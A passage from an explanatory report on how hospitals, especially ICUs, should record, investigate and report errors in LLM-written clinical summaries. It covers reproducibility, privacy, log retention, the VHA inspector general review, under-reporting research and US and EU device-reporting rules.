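| Treatment of the reaction and its outcome | User response and corrective action |

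Balendran and colleagues would also include the sequence of events, the work environment and information about the reporter. These details matter if, for example, the doctor read the draft between two emergencies.

An incident report about an LLM needs to include the output itself, because a version number is much less informative than a drug's batch number. Every vial from a batch of noradrenaline should contain the same drug, but the same version of an LLM can write 0.15 for one patient and 1.5 for the next.

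Drug reports describe a reaction as "suspected" because a report alone can't establish that the drug caused it. To investigate, doctors may stop the drug and see whether the reaction resolves (dechallenge), or give it again and see whether the reaction returns (rechallenge). For AI, Balendran and colleagues propose trying to reproduce the error, then removing or changing one part of the system at a time to find which part is responsible. Unlike rechallenge with a drug, rerunning a model on a saved record can't hurt the patient, but the test is informative only if the investigator can recreate the conditions in which the error occurred.

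### Why LLM errors are hard to reproduce

An LLM's output varies from run to run, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce the error. Suppose the summary tool writes 1.5 for this patient in 1 run out of 50. An investigator who reruns the record 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing only correct drafts, and would need about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. If the report contains only "the AI got the dose wrong", an investigator who sees 20 correct drafts may conclude that the doctor misread the screen.

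By the time someone investigates the noradrenaline error, the software may also have changed, and the version that produced the error may no longer be available. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, point out that people who use an LLM through a chat window usually can't tell which version they are using. A vendor can also make the answers worse by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. Updates are common in other medical AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of US-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates.

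The patient's record changes too. The tool drafted its summary from the chart as it stood at 2:10 a.m. By 7 a.m. the chart will contain new blood results and nursing notes, and perhaps a different noradrenaline rate. If a mistyped note caused the error, the doctor will rightly have corrected it, and a new draft will be correct too. A hospital's record system often keeps old versions of entries, but the summary tool may not be able to read them.

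Unless the patient needs attention first, the doctor should save the evidence before regenerating the draft or correcting the chart. The doctor should copy the full output word for word, the suspect chart entry, the prompt if someone typed one, and any version or draft number on the screen, and note the exact time.

A paraphrase loses details that may matter later. "The noradrenaline was ten times too high" leaves unclear whether the draft had the wrong number or the wrong units. If the error came from a chatbot, the doctor should save the whole conversation, because earlier messages are part of the input. Moëll and Sand Aronsson add that long conversations can confuse a model, and that chat windows don't directly show how much text the model is handling.

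Screenshots contain patient data, so they belong in the hospital's reporting system and not on a doctor's phone. If the form can't accept attachments, the draft's identification number and the exact time should at least let the informatics lead find the log entry.

### An error from a personal chatbot account

Suppose the hospital's tool is switched off and the doctor types the patient's details into a chatbot on a personal phone. The chatbot recommends a dose that the doctor recognises as dangerous and ignores. The hospital has no log of the exchange, and the only copy it could obtain is in an account the doctor can delete.

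The two incidents to document are a near miss involving a dose and a possible breach of confidentiality. Devanand and colleagues warn that public LLM services may log prompts, retain the data or use it to retrain models, and rule out entering identifiable patient data even for low-risk work. In the UK, *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* advises surgeons not to put identifiable data into a non-regulated LLM and to comply with the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

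Removing a patient's name may not be enough to prevent identification. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a hypothetical specialist who pastes anonymised but very specific details of a rare case into a public LLM. They treat this as a breach of hospital policy and of privacy rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or the EU's GDPR, because someone might identify the patient from the combination of details. Whether a particular exchange broke the law depends on how easily the details could identify the patient, which is a question for the hospital's privacy officer.

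The doctor should stop entering patient data, copy the conversation into the hospital's restricted system, and record the product, account type and any visible version. Deleting the conversation immediately would destroy the evidence, but leaving it in the account prolongs the exposure, so the privacy officer should decide promptly when the doctor deletes it. If the advice affected treatment, the doctor needs to record that in the chart, even if the source is embarrassing.

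A doctor who expects punishment for using a chatbot on their phone may report nothing. Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that outright bans lead staff to hide their use, and they recommend anonymous surveys in which staff can describe even unauthorised use. A survey can reveal that staff use personal chatbots, but it won't preserve the prompt and output from a particular incident.

### An output with another patient's details

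Suppose the draft for the man with sepsis includes the name and positive HIV test of a woman in another bed. The team might treat him for an infection he doesn't have, and everyone who opens his summary learns something private about her.

The error could come from a laboratory result in the wrong chart, software that fetched two records instead of one, or text left in the input from an earlier request. Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention a study of antibiotic prescribing in which LLMs repeated personal information from their prompts.

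His chart should state that the summary contained another patient's information and that staff withdrew it, without naming her. Her chart needs no entry about the summary unless the error affected her care. The doctor should check whether it did, because a result filed in his chart by mistake may be missing from hers.

When an output discloses a patient's name and diagnosis, the incident report still needs to include the exact output, but most people who read the report don't need those details. The doctor filing the report can include a redacted copy and put the original in a restricted attachment that only the investigators and the privacy officer can open. Balendran and colleagues suggest private databases for sensitive reports, with access limited to the people responsible for analysing them. Forwarding a screenshot of the output to colleagues as a warning would disclose the patient's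 diagnosis again.

### Who can obtain the records

In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects some safety reports from use in lawsuits. A hospital can send reports to a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally listed body that collects and analyses confidential safety reports from providers. Information that the hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it becomes "patient safety work product". According to *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, this material may identify patients, staff and people who report errors, and the law allows its disclosure only in very limited situations.

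The legal protection for confidential reports doesn't cover the chart. HHS's guidance document *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) excludes medical records, other original patient or provider information, and anything a hospital prepares for another purpose, such as a mandatory report to a state. A hospital therefore can't keep a patient's dose from his lawyers by putting it only in a confidential report, since the doctor has to record it in the chart anyway.

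The guidance's treatment of medical equipment offers an analogy for LLM logs, which it doesn't mention. The protection doesn't cover original maintenance logs, but it can cover an account of a possible malfunction if a hospital writes it after an incident solely for a PSO. By the same reasoning, a lawyer in the US could probably obtain the summary tool's routine log, but perhaps not an analysis of that log written for a PSO. Copying the log into the analysis wouldn't protect the original. Protecting a written statement also doesn't prevent a witness from testifying about what they saw.

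HHS also treats information revealing that a report was made through this system as protected. That gives US hospitals a legal reason to leave the incident report out of the chart. Hospitals in other countries can't rely on this US law and need local advice. Devanand and colleagues, writing for Australian ICUs, report that clinical use of LLMs lacks clear medicolegal frameworks and that the models are difficult to audit.

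### How long to keep the logs

The EU AI Act will require organisations that deploy a high-risk AI system to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 places a similar duty on the companies that provide the systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

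These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU has deferred the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and for AI embedded in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. The duties may never apply to some summary tools. Haimovich and Fazel caution against automatically putting administrative software, documentation aids and diagnostic systems in the same legal category.

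An ICU therefore can't assume that a log will still exist when someone asks for it. If a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, an investigator who starts in the sixth week may have only the doctor's screenshot. The hospital should set the retention period in its contract and ask the vendor to preserve the relevant entry as soon as someone reports an error. Keeping everything indefinitely also has a drawback, because a log of prompts and outputs amounts to a second copy of many patients' charts. Haimovich and Fazel advise hospitals to check how long a vendor retains data, which subcontractors handle it, whether it crosses borders and whether the vendor reuses it to train models.

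AI scribes raise a harder question about retention because their source is a conversation. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* disputes a proposal to keep transcripts and other source material for a specified period so that clinicians or patients can check AI-written documents. It notes that hospitals already keep written clinical notes and routinely keep clinicians' summaries without a transcript of the conversation. This is a fair objection to storing transcripts of every family meeting for years, but without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a scribe invented a sentence or a relative said it. A hospital could delete most transcripts after a short period and lock those linked to a reported error until the investigation ends.

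When a tool summarises charts, the hospital already has the source documents, so the log only needs to identify which entries the model received and which version of each.

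## Reporting within the hospital

Devanand and colleagues tell clinicians to report a bad output through their department's pathway, but don't say who should receive the report. The junior doctor in the invented case has withdrawn the draft, saved a copy and started an incident form. If nobody with the right knowledge reads that form, the cause of the misplaced decimal point may never be found, and the doctor has little reason to file another.

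### From the bedside and back

The reporting route proposed below is untested. It uses the incident system the hospital already has for falls and drug errors.

| Step | Who | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The doctor or nurse who found the error | Tells the nurse in charge and files the form | Before the end of the shift |
| Triage | The unit's safety lead, usually a senior nurse or doctor | Checks that the patient is safe, grades the severity and decides who else needs to know | The next morning, or at once if the error reached a patient |
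| Hospital review | The patient safety team | Looks for the same fault in other wards' reports and brings in pharmacy or the privacy officer if needed | Within a few days |
| Decision about the tool | The group that governs AI tools | Looks for the cause with the informatics lead and the vendor, then repairs, restricts, withdraws or restarts the tool | The same day for serious or repeated errors, otherwise at its next meeting |
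| Reply | The safety lead | Tells the reporter what the hospital found and changed | Within two weeks, even if the cause is still unknown |

The safety lead should triage the report because grading it takes clinical knowledge. Someone who has never worked with noradrenaline can't tell that 1.5 instead of 0.15 is far more serious than most typing errors. The tool's clinical owner should contribute to the investigation but not grade the report, because they have a stake in the tool. At night, the nurse in charge can decide whether the report needs a phone call or can wait for the safety lead.

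Devanand and colleagues would leave Tier 2 work, which includes the overnight summaries, with the department. That makes sense for deciding who may use a tool, but reports should also go to the hospital's safety team, because other wards may run the same software and the ICU can't see their drafts.

Others have proposed parts of this route. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest reviewing serious events in real time and the rest periodically in aggregate. They would escalate serious or recurrent events, event rates above the hospital's tolerance, and unresolved safety concerns. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a survey of staff at one Romanian centre, recommends that hospitals decide in advance which events require an internal report, a vendor review or a conversation with the patient. The paper acknowledges that its survey can't show whether such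 arrangements work. Moëll and Sand Aronsson provide a standard form for LLM incidents and near misses, along with a mandate for a hospital LLM committee.

### Why a help-desk ticket is not enough

The IT help desk is poorly suited to handling a wrong number in a summary, though a doctor may think of it first. Its job is to get software working again, and the summary tool never stopped working. A technician might regenerate the draft, see 0.15 and close the ticket. Because the ticket has no field for potential harm, it may also wait in the same queue as reports of broken printers. The patient safety team may never see it, in which case nobody would connect it with a similar error on another ward.

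A ticket is still useful for preserving the log and starting the technical investigation, so the safety lead can open one and link it to the incident report. The hospital should close the incident only when someone has also answered the clinical questions, such as whether the same fault affected other patients.

### The Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that provides health care for military veterans, gave staff language models before it had a way to handle reports about them. The VA Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog within the department, began a review in October 2025. It published one concern early, in the January 2026 memorandum *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and released its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools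 for Clinical Use*, in June 2026.

The review covered two general-purpose chatbots that staff may use with patient information, VA GPT (built by the department) and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical details with an instruction and can copy the answer into the patient's record. Neither could search the web during the review, so their information was out of date. VHA later reported that it had enabled web search in Copilot Chat.

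Nobody knows how often clinicians use these tools, because the VA has no way to measure it. The inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. They classed 79 as clinical, of which 56 were for drafting notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes. These prompts show some of what staff do with the tools, but people who share prompts are probably keener on the tools than most.

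The larger published figures don't measure clinical use either. MeriTalk's *VA Reports 367 AI Use Cases in 2025 as Deployments Expand* says the VA had signed up over 95,000 users for VA GPT. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) says more than 50,000 staff use commercial AI products, including Copilot Chat. Both figures cover the whole department and every kind of work. The inspectors also counted active users of two online discussion sites about AI over 90 days, 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, suggests that press reports of more than 15,000 chatbot users added these two counts together. That sum would count people who read or posted about AI, some of them perhaps twice.

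In the January memorandum, the inspector general warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff, worked informally with the VA's chief AI officer, and they introduced the chatbots without coordinating with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors about one meeting with VHA's digital health office and further approaches that were unsuccessful. Inspector General Cheryl Mason told WMAR-2 News in *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that each clinician was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report.

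VHA shares an incident reporting system with the military's Defense Health Agency, and the system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. In 2025 the patient safety centre had asked the agency to add AI to the system's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The centre's AI lead explained that a safety manager might file an event by its outcome without identifying the chatbot's part in it. VHA also couldn't tell which records had been written with AI, so it couldn't check old notes for errors.

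The empty search is very weak evidence that the chatbots were safe. The study by Asgari and colleagues, which the VA Office of Inspector General cites, found hallucinations in about 1.5% of sentences. Of these, 44% were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. At those rates, a 20-sentence note would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one major hallucination if the errors occurred independently. VHA's tools may make more or fewer errors, but some almost certainly occurred. Staff either didn't notice them, corrected them without reporting them, or reported the result without mentioning AI.

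VHA treated Ambient AI Scribe, which it was piloting, much more cautiously than the chatbots. The VA classed the scribe as "high-impact" under federal rules, which require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, user feedback and a way to appeal. The chatbots were not classed this way, though most of the clinical prompts that staff shared were for similar work. A doctor could therefore paste a transcript into a chatbot and get a draft note without the safeguards required for the scribe.

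VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a record. The leaders avoided heavy controls because they wanted staff to have access quickly and because a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy around AI. But the same memorandum requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. Even if each user is responsible for checking a note, users need somewhere to report any problems they find.

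The inspector general recommended that VHA:

1. define which clinical uses of the chatbots are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks;
2. evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should also apply to the chatbots;
3. build monitoring of AI risks into its patient safety programmes and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

VHA agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. It had already given the patient safety centre a seat on an AI assessment committee after the January memorandum. The centre plans to add an AI category to the incident system, work with the Defense Health Agency on the change and teach staff to recognise AI's role in an event.

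The case is good evidence that a large incident system can miss a new technology entirely. It does not show how much harm the chatbots caused, because neither publication describes an injured patient and the inspectors relied on documents and interviews with leaders. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to review some of their material, then checked its output against the sources.

### ECRI's survey

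Staff elsewhere seem unsure about AI errors too. ECRI (2026) asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, about AI errors in the past year. Of these, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent (about 11 people) reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

ECRI didn't say in its announcement how it chose the 124 respondents, and people who have seen an AI error may be more willing to answer. ECRI also had an interest in drawing attention to the problem, because it published the results while inviting hospitals to send AI incidents to its own reporting network. Even if the sample were random, the true figure would probably lie between 23% and 39% for the reported 31%, and between 5% and 15% for the reported 9%.

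The survey can't provide an error rate, because it counts people, not outputs. One respondent may have seen a single bad draft and another fifty, and two colleagues may have described the same event. The survey also covers all kinds of AI. Respondents encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into records and LLM assistants or chatbots (31% each). Still, if the respondents judged correctly, some AI errors have reached care. The 35% who were unsure are also a concern, since many of them would normally read their hospital's incident reports.

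### Why staff don't report

Hospitals missed many patient injuries long before they had language models. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined harm to hospitalised Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older. The office had identified the events in an earlier review of patients discharged in October 2018, and it asked the hospitals whether their incident reports or other surveillance had captured them.

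Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes replies from 154 hospitals about 266 events. The hospitals had captured 94 of the events (35%) and missed 49%. The status of the other 16% was unclear, so the true share of missed events could be from 49% to 65%. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

Staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, often because they saw it as a known complication or an expected side effect. In other missed cases, recording that kind of event wasn't standard practice at the hospital. All 266 events had injured a patient, so the study provides no rate for near misses. However, a doctor who doesn't report an injury seems even less likely to report a wrong number that injured nobody.

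Capuzzo, Nawfal and colleagues (2005), in *Reporting of unintended events in an intensive care unit*, studied reporting in two four-bed ICUs at an Italian teaching hospital for four weeks. They asked staff to report anything unintended that had reduced, or could have reduced, a patient's margin of safety. On weekday mornings in the last two weeks, a trainee doctor in each unit secretly kept a separate count. The observers recorded 34 events. Staff reported 13 of these and none that the observers had missed.

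The conditions for reporting were unusually good. The researchers had promised not to punish anyone, tested the form with staff and left copies on the nursing desk. The units' director encouraged reporting on ward rounds and discussed the more important reports every week. Staff still did not report 21 of the 34 events, so removing punishment and simplifying the form may not be enough.

Some events had probably become too familiar to seem worth reporting. Eleven of the 34 involved switched-off alarms on ventilators or oxygen monitors, and Capuzzo and colleagues were surprised that staff were unaware of this kind of problem. ICU staff who correct small mistakes in AI drafts every night could get used to them in the same way. Staff recorded 4 events per 100 patient days at night, compared with 22 in the morning. Because the observers worked only in the mornings, it is unclear how much of that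 gap reflects quieter nights and how much reflects missing reports. The study is small and over 20 years old, but it is one of few that compare what ICU staff report with what an observer sees.

Worry about disciplinary action, fear of blame and forgetting were the main barriers to reporting in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, a survey of 308 nurses in 15 Jordanian hospitals. The nurses knew a good deal about incident reporting but rated their own practice as moderate. VHA's plan for the chatbots includes penalties for inappropriate use, which could deter a clinician from making a report that would reveal a broken rule. A hospital could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly, while still dealing with deliberate or repeated misuse.

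Effort and lack of feedback also deter reporting. *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* describes a survey in which 77.4% of health workers had filed no incident report in the previous 12 months. Lack of feedback discouraged 31.3% of respondents, and long or complex forms discouraged 30.3%. Correcting a number in an AI draft takes seconds, while even a short form takes several minutes, so a tired doctor can easily treat the correction as ordinary editing and not report the error.

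Reports also often lead to no change. Of 48 captured events for which the HHS inspectors had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after only 11. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), the management consultant Mark Graban argues that the findings suggest staff fail to report more because they have learned that reporting changes nothing than because they are afraid. That is his interpretation, and the Jordanian nurses did put fear first. The two problems need different remedies in any case, because a promise not to punish staff doesn't help a doctor whose earlier reports received no reply.

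Doctors may need particular encouragement to report incidents. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* cites a study of newborn care in which nurses filed 88% of reports, and suggests that doctors may lack time or leave reporting to the nurse. In the Italian ICUs, where the director urged doctors to report, they filed 56 of the 67 reports. A unit that relies on nurses to report would get few reports of problems in AI drafts that only doctors read.

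### Everything, or only what matters

Hospitals could ask staff to report every implausible output or only those above some threshold. Read literally, Devanand and colleagues' instruction requires the former.

The case for reporting everything is that near misses can reveal a weakness before it injures anyone, and one clinician can't tell which small errors matter. Even a wrong date in a summary may be the first sign that the software is reading the wrong entry, and the next wrong entry could be a drug dose. Thresholds also tend to depend on judgements about harm, which many of the hospitals in the HHS study got wrong. Staff who must decide whether an error is serious enough can usually find a reason not to report it.

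The main reason for a threshold is the number of reports staff would have to file without one. If ICU summaries had as many omissions as those Lin and colleagues studied (5.6 each), a 12-bed unit would have 67 a night. At five minutes a form, reporting them would take more than five and a half hours. The two Italian ICUs filed 67 reports in four weeks. Staff would soon stop complying, and the safety lead would have to find the tenfold dose error among dozens of missing blood results. Hospitals that investigated only 17 of 48 injuries are unlikely to investigate 67 omissions a night.

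Both sides are partly right, because the hospital needs to know about small errors but doesn't need a full report from a clinician each time. The dispute is much easier to settle if the effort of reporting depends on how much harm the error could do.

### Three levels of reporting

A unit could use the following rule, which is a proposal and has not had a trial.

| Level | What it covers | What the clinician does | Who follows it up |
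|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate report | Any error that affected care, could have caused serious harm if someone had believed it, or disclosed another patient's details | Tells the nurse in charge and files the incident form before the end of the shift | The safety lead, the next morning or at once |
| One-tap flag | A wrong, invented or missing clinical fact that someone caught and that was unlikely to cause serious harm | Presses a button beside the draft, which saves the text, time and software version | The informatics lead, every working day |
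| Periodic audit | All drafts, including those in which nobody noticed anything wrong | Corrects minor errors as usual | A clinician who compares a random sample with the charts each month |

The clinician chooses a level by asking what could reasonably have happened if a colleague had believed the draft. Whether anyone did believe it affects the urgency, but a dangerous error should not be classed as minor because someone happened to catch it. A clinician who can't decide between a flag and a report should file a report. The full form should be needed rarely enough to make this practical. If 1 summary in 100 contained a serious error, a 12-bed unit would file fewer than one report a week.

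A tired doctor may press the button instead of filing the full report an error deserves. The informatics lead should therefore pass any flag about a drug, an allergy or a patient's identity to the safety lead on the same day, and the safety lead can ask the doctor for the missing details. Several flags for the same fault should become one incident report. Staff still need the ordinary form for errors from a personal chatbot or in a printed summary, because the button can't be used for those.

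An audit is necessary because the other two levels depend on someone noticing the error. Capuzzo and colleagues concluded that observers can provide valuable information about an ICU in a few days, and a reviewer with the charts could do something similar for AI drafts. The auditor needs time set aside for this, which a junior doctor working at 3 a.m. does not have.

### The rule applied to three errors

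The doctor who caught the noradrenaline error needs to report it immediately, because it could have caused serious harm if a nurse had believed the draft. A reporting threshold based on actual harm would exclude it. The doctor tells the nurse in charge, files the short form and goes back to work. In the morning, the safety lead grades the potential harm as severe and sends the report to the patient safety team and the AI governance group, because the unit has stopped its overnight summaries. The doctor should hear the result even if the investigators can't find the cause.

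Suppose the nurse had set the pump to 1.5 because of the draft, and the patient's blood pressure had risen sharply before anyone noticed. The error belongs at the same level, but the response is more urgent. The team treats the patient first, then calls the consultant and informs the hospital's on-call manager that night. A senior clinician tells the family what happened, and the safety lead begins the review that night.

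Staff could easily record this version in the incident system as "wrong infusion rate, nurse error", with no mention of the model. VHA's safety centre described the same weakness. The form should therefore require staff to say whether AI-written text played any part, with "unsure" as an option. Investigators should also ask why an unchecked draft was available to the nurse. If they only send the nurse for retraining, the same draft can mislead the next nurse, and others will learn to keep quiet about their mistakes.

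A misspelt name usually needs no report. If the draft has "Jonson" for "Johnson" and the hospital number is correct, the doctor fixes the spelling, and the audit can count the error if it samples that draft. The same misspelling every night is worth flagging because the software may be taking the name from the wrong place. But if there is a Mr Jonson in the next bed, the doctor should file an immediate report, because someone could give one man the other's drugs.

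## Reporting to outside bodies

The hospital in the invented case has withdrawn the draft with the noradrenaline error (1.5 instead of 0.15) and stopped the overnight summaries. It can't repair the vendor's software or see whether drafts in other hospitals have the same misplaced decimal point. A manufacturer, a regulator or an independent safety body may be able to help. Any legal duty to tell them depends mainly on whether the software is a medical device, and for many uses of language models the answer is no or unclear.

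### When a language model is a medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Software must meet all four of these criteria to qualify:

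1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

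The guidance gives examples of software functions but doesn't rule on named products. The table therefore contains inferences from it, not FDA decisions.

| Product | Likely US status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Not a device | The company markets it for diagnosis or treatment |
| Summariser built into the record system | Probably not a device if it only restates the record for clinicians | It interprets trends from monitors or tells clinicians what to do |
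| Software that recommends treatment in a time-critical setting | A device | The decision allows enough time for a clinician to review the advice, and the software meets the other criteria |

A general chatbot usually falls outside the definition of a medical device because a product's status depends on what its maker intends it for. The FDA applies this reasoning to activity monitors, which aren't medical devices unless the maker intends or markets them for a medical purpose. Asking a chatbot about noradrenaline doesn't change what its maker intended. If a company sold the same model as an adviser for ICU doctors, the intended use would be different and the four criteria would matter.

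An LLM sold for clinical advice could still meet these criteria. The FDA's revised guidance lists AI among the methods a developer might have to explain, although the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as silent on AI. At a March town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that LLM software can qualify if it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends giving users a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, and alerting them to missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. A few citations under an answer would provide only part of this information.

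The summariser is harder to classify. The FDA lists patient summaries among its non-device functions, but its two examples are narrow. One recommends assessments before discharge, and the other gathers possible instructions and medication needs for discharge papers. An ICU summary also draws on far more measurements. The FDA doesn't generally regard routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters as a pattern, but it does classify software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration as a device. A summary that copies the latest blood pressure is probably outside the device rules, but one that describes the patient as "increasingly unstable since 2 a.m." might be analysing a pattern. An LLM can write either from the same chart, so a vendor's software may produce the second kind of summary even if the vendor intends only the first.

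Software that gives time-critical advice is the clearest case of a device. The FDA considers software a device if it sounds an alarm for sepsis, or if it assesses the likelihood of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and recommends an antidote. The agency reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. By the same reasoning, an LLM that recommended a noradrenaline dose while a patient's blood pressure was falling would be a device.

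Use in an ICU doesn't by itself determine whether software is a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, includes a non-device example in which software reads a hospitalised patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate escalation is a device. The boundary is still vague because, as Covington points out, the FDA hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Its officials said at the town hall that a prediction of a heart problem within 24 hours fails the independent-review criterion, but that other predictions over the same period might pass.

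The FDA could also regulate software that gives only one recommendation, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A tool for urgent dosing wouldn't qualify for this exception because it would fail the independent-review criterion.

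Device status is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an individual error is. The draft with the tenfold overdose may come from software that no device regulator oversees, but if a nurse set the pump from it, the patient would suffer the same harm as if the software were regulated.

### What each outside body can do

| Body | What it can do that the hospital can't | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
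| Manufacturer | Inspect the software, look for the fault at other hospitals, correct it and warn every customer | Has a commercial reason to blame the chart or the user |
| Regulator | Require reports from manufacturers, investigate a product across the country and take legal action | Device powers may not extend to a chatbot or summariser |
| Independent safety body | Compare reports from hospitals that use different products, and warn others without identifying the hospital | Can't force a manufacturer to change anything |

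The hospital should tell the vendor about the noradrenaline error the same morning, whatever the software's legal status. Only the vendor can quickly check whether an update has affected other customers. If the hospital suspects the vendor is playing down the fault, it has good reason to inform an independent body as well.

### United States

If the software is a device, the hospital has reporting duties as a "device user facility". Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, it must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days of becoming aware of it. It must report a serious injury within the same period to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. The hospital must also file an annual report by 1 January. Reporting a malfunction that injured nobody is voluntary.

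Manufacturers have a wider duty. They must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, according to ComplianceOnline's *Medical Device Reporting*. The federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives them 30 calendar days to report after they learn of a reportable event from any source. A hospital's voluntary message to a manufacturer can therefore start a legal deadline. Some events require a report within five working days, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

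The rules can also lead a hospital to report to the wrong company. Suppose the nurse had set the pump to 1.5 because of the draft, and the patient had been seriously injured. The pump is a device, although the summariser might not be, and US rules count user error as a way a device can contribute to an injury. The hospital might therefore have to notify the pump's manufacturer, which can't fix the language model. The report should mention the AI draft, and the hospital should send a separate account to the summariser's vendor.

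Voluntary reporting can cover software whether or not it is a medical device. For example, a hospital can send a confidential report to a patient safety organization (PSO). ECRI says the PSO it runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has collected more than 8 million safety reports of all kinds.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The guidance recommends voluntary reporting of AI safety events to an independent organisation, with reports "blinded" so that they don't identify the patient or the hospital. It covers near misses as well as harm, and gives unsafe recommendations and a major drop in performance after an update as examples.

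The guidance recommends using existing channels where possible. Staff would record the event in the hospital's incident system, and the hospital would then send de-identified details through a patient safety organization (PSO) or another established route. If the tool is a regulated device, the hospital would also report to the FDA. The noradrenaline error is a good example of an event to report this way. However, a hospital that ignored the advice would not break any device law, and the guidance sets no deadline for reports.

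The guidance also mentions a Health AI Registry, which CHAI was planning in 2025, as an example of voluntary reporting, but gives no opening date. A hospital shouldn't make the registry part of its procedure until it has confirmed that the registry accepts incident reports and found out who can read the reports.

The Joint Commission followed the guidance with a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems in 2026. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, its standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The guidance listed voluntary reporting among its seven elements. None of the certification's areas has reporting in its title, though monitoring could include it. The Joint Commission certifies the organisation and not its AI products, so the certificate is not evidence that a hospital's summariser states doses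 correctly.

ECRI offers a more direct route for a hospital that wants a particular error examined. On 25 August 2026 it expanded its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports about medical technology since 1972, to include AI errors explicitly. The service is free and confidential, and it accepts incorrect outputs that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI promises to investigate every report and tell the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it can issue a hazard report to manufacturers, providers and regulators.

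ECRI's expanded service is the closest match in the US for the noradrenaline near miss, because the reporter doesn't first have to establish that the summariser is a device. The service is only weeks old and ECRI has released no results from it, so its promise to investigate every AI report hasn't yet been tested by a large volume of reports. Reporting to ECRI doesn't discharge any legal duty to report elsewhere.

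### European Union

The EU has separate rules for medical devices and for AI. Its Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose advice a clinician can review, so software that informs diagnosis or treatment is more likely to count as a device than in the US. A summariser's status depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. Software that only stores or transmits records is generally not a device, but an LLM that selects facts for a treatment decision does more than that.

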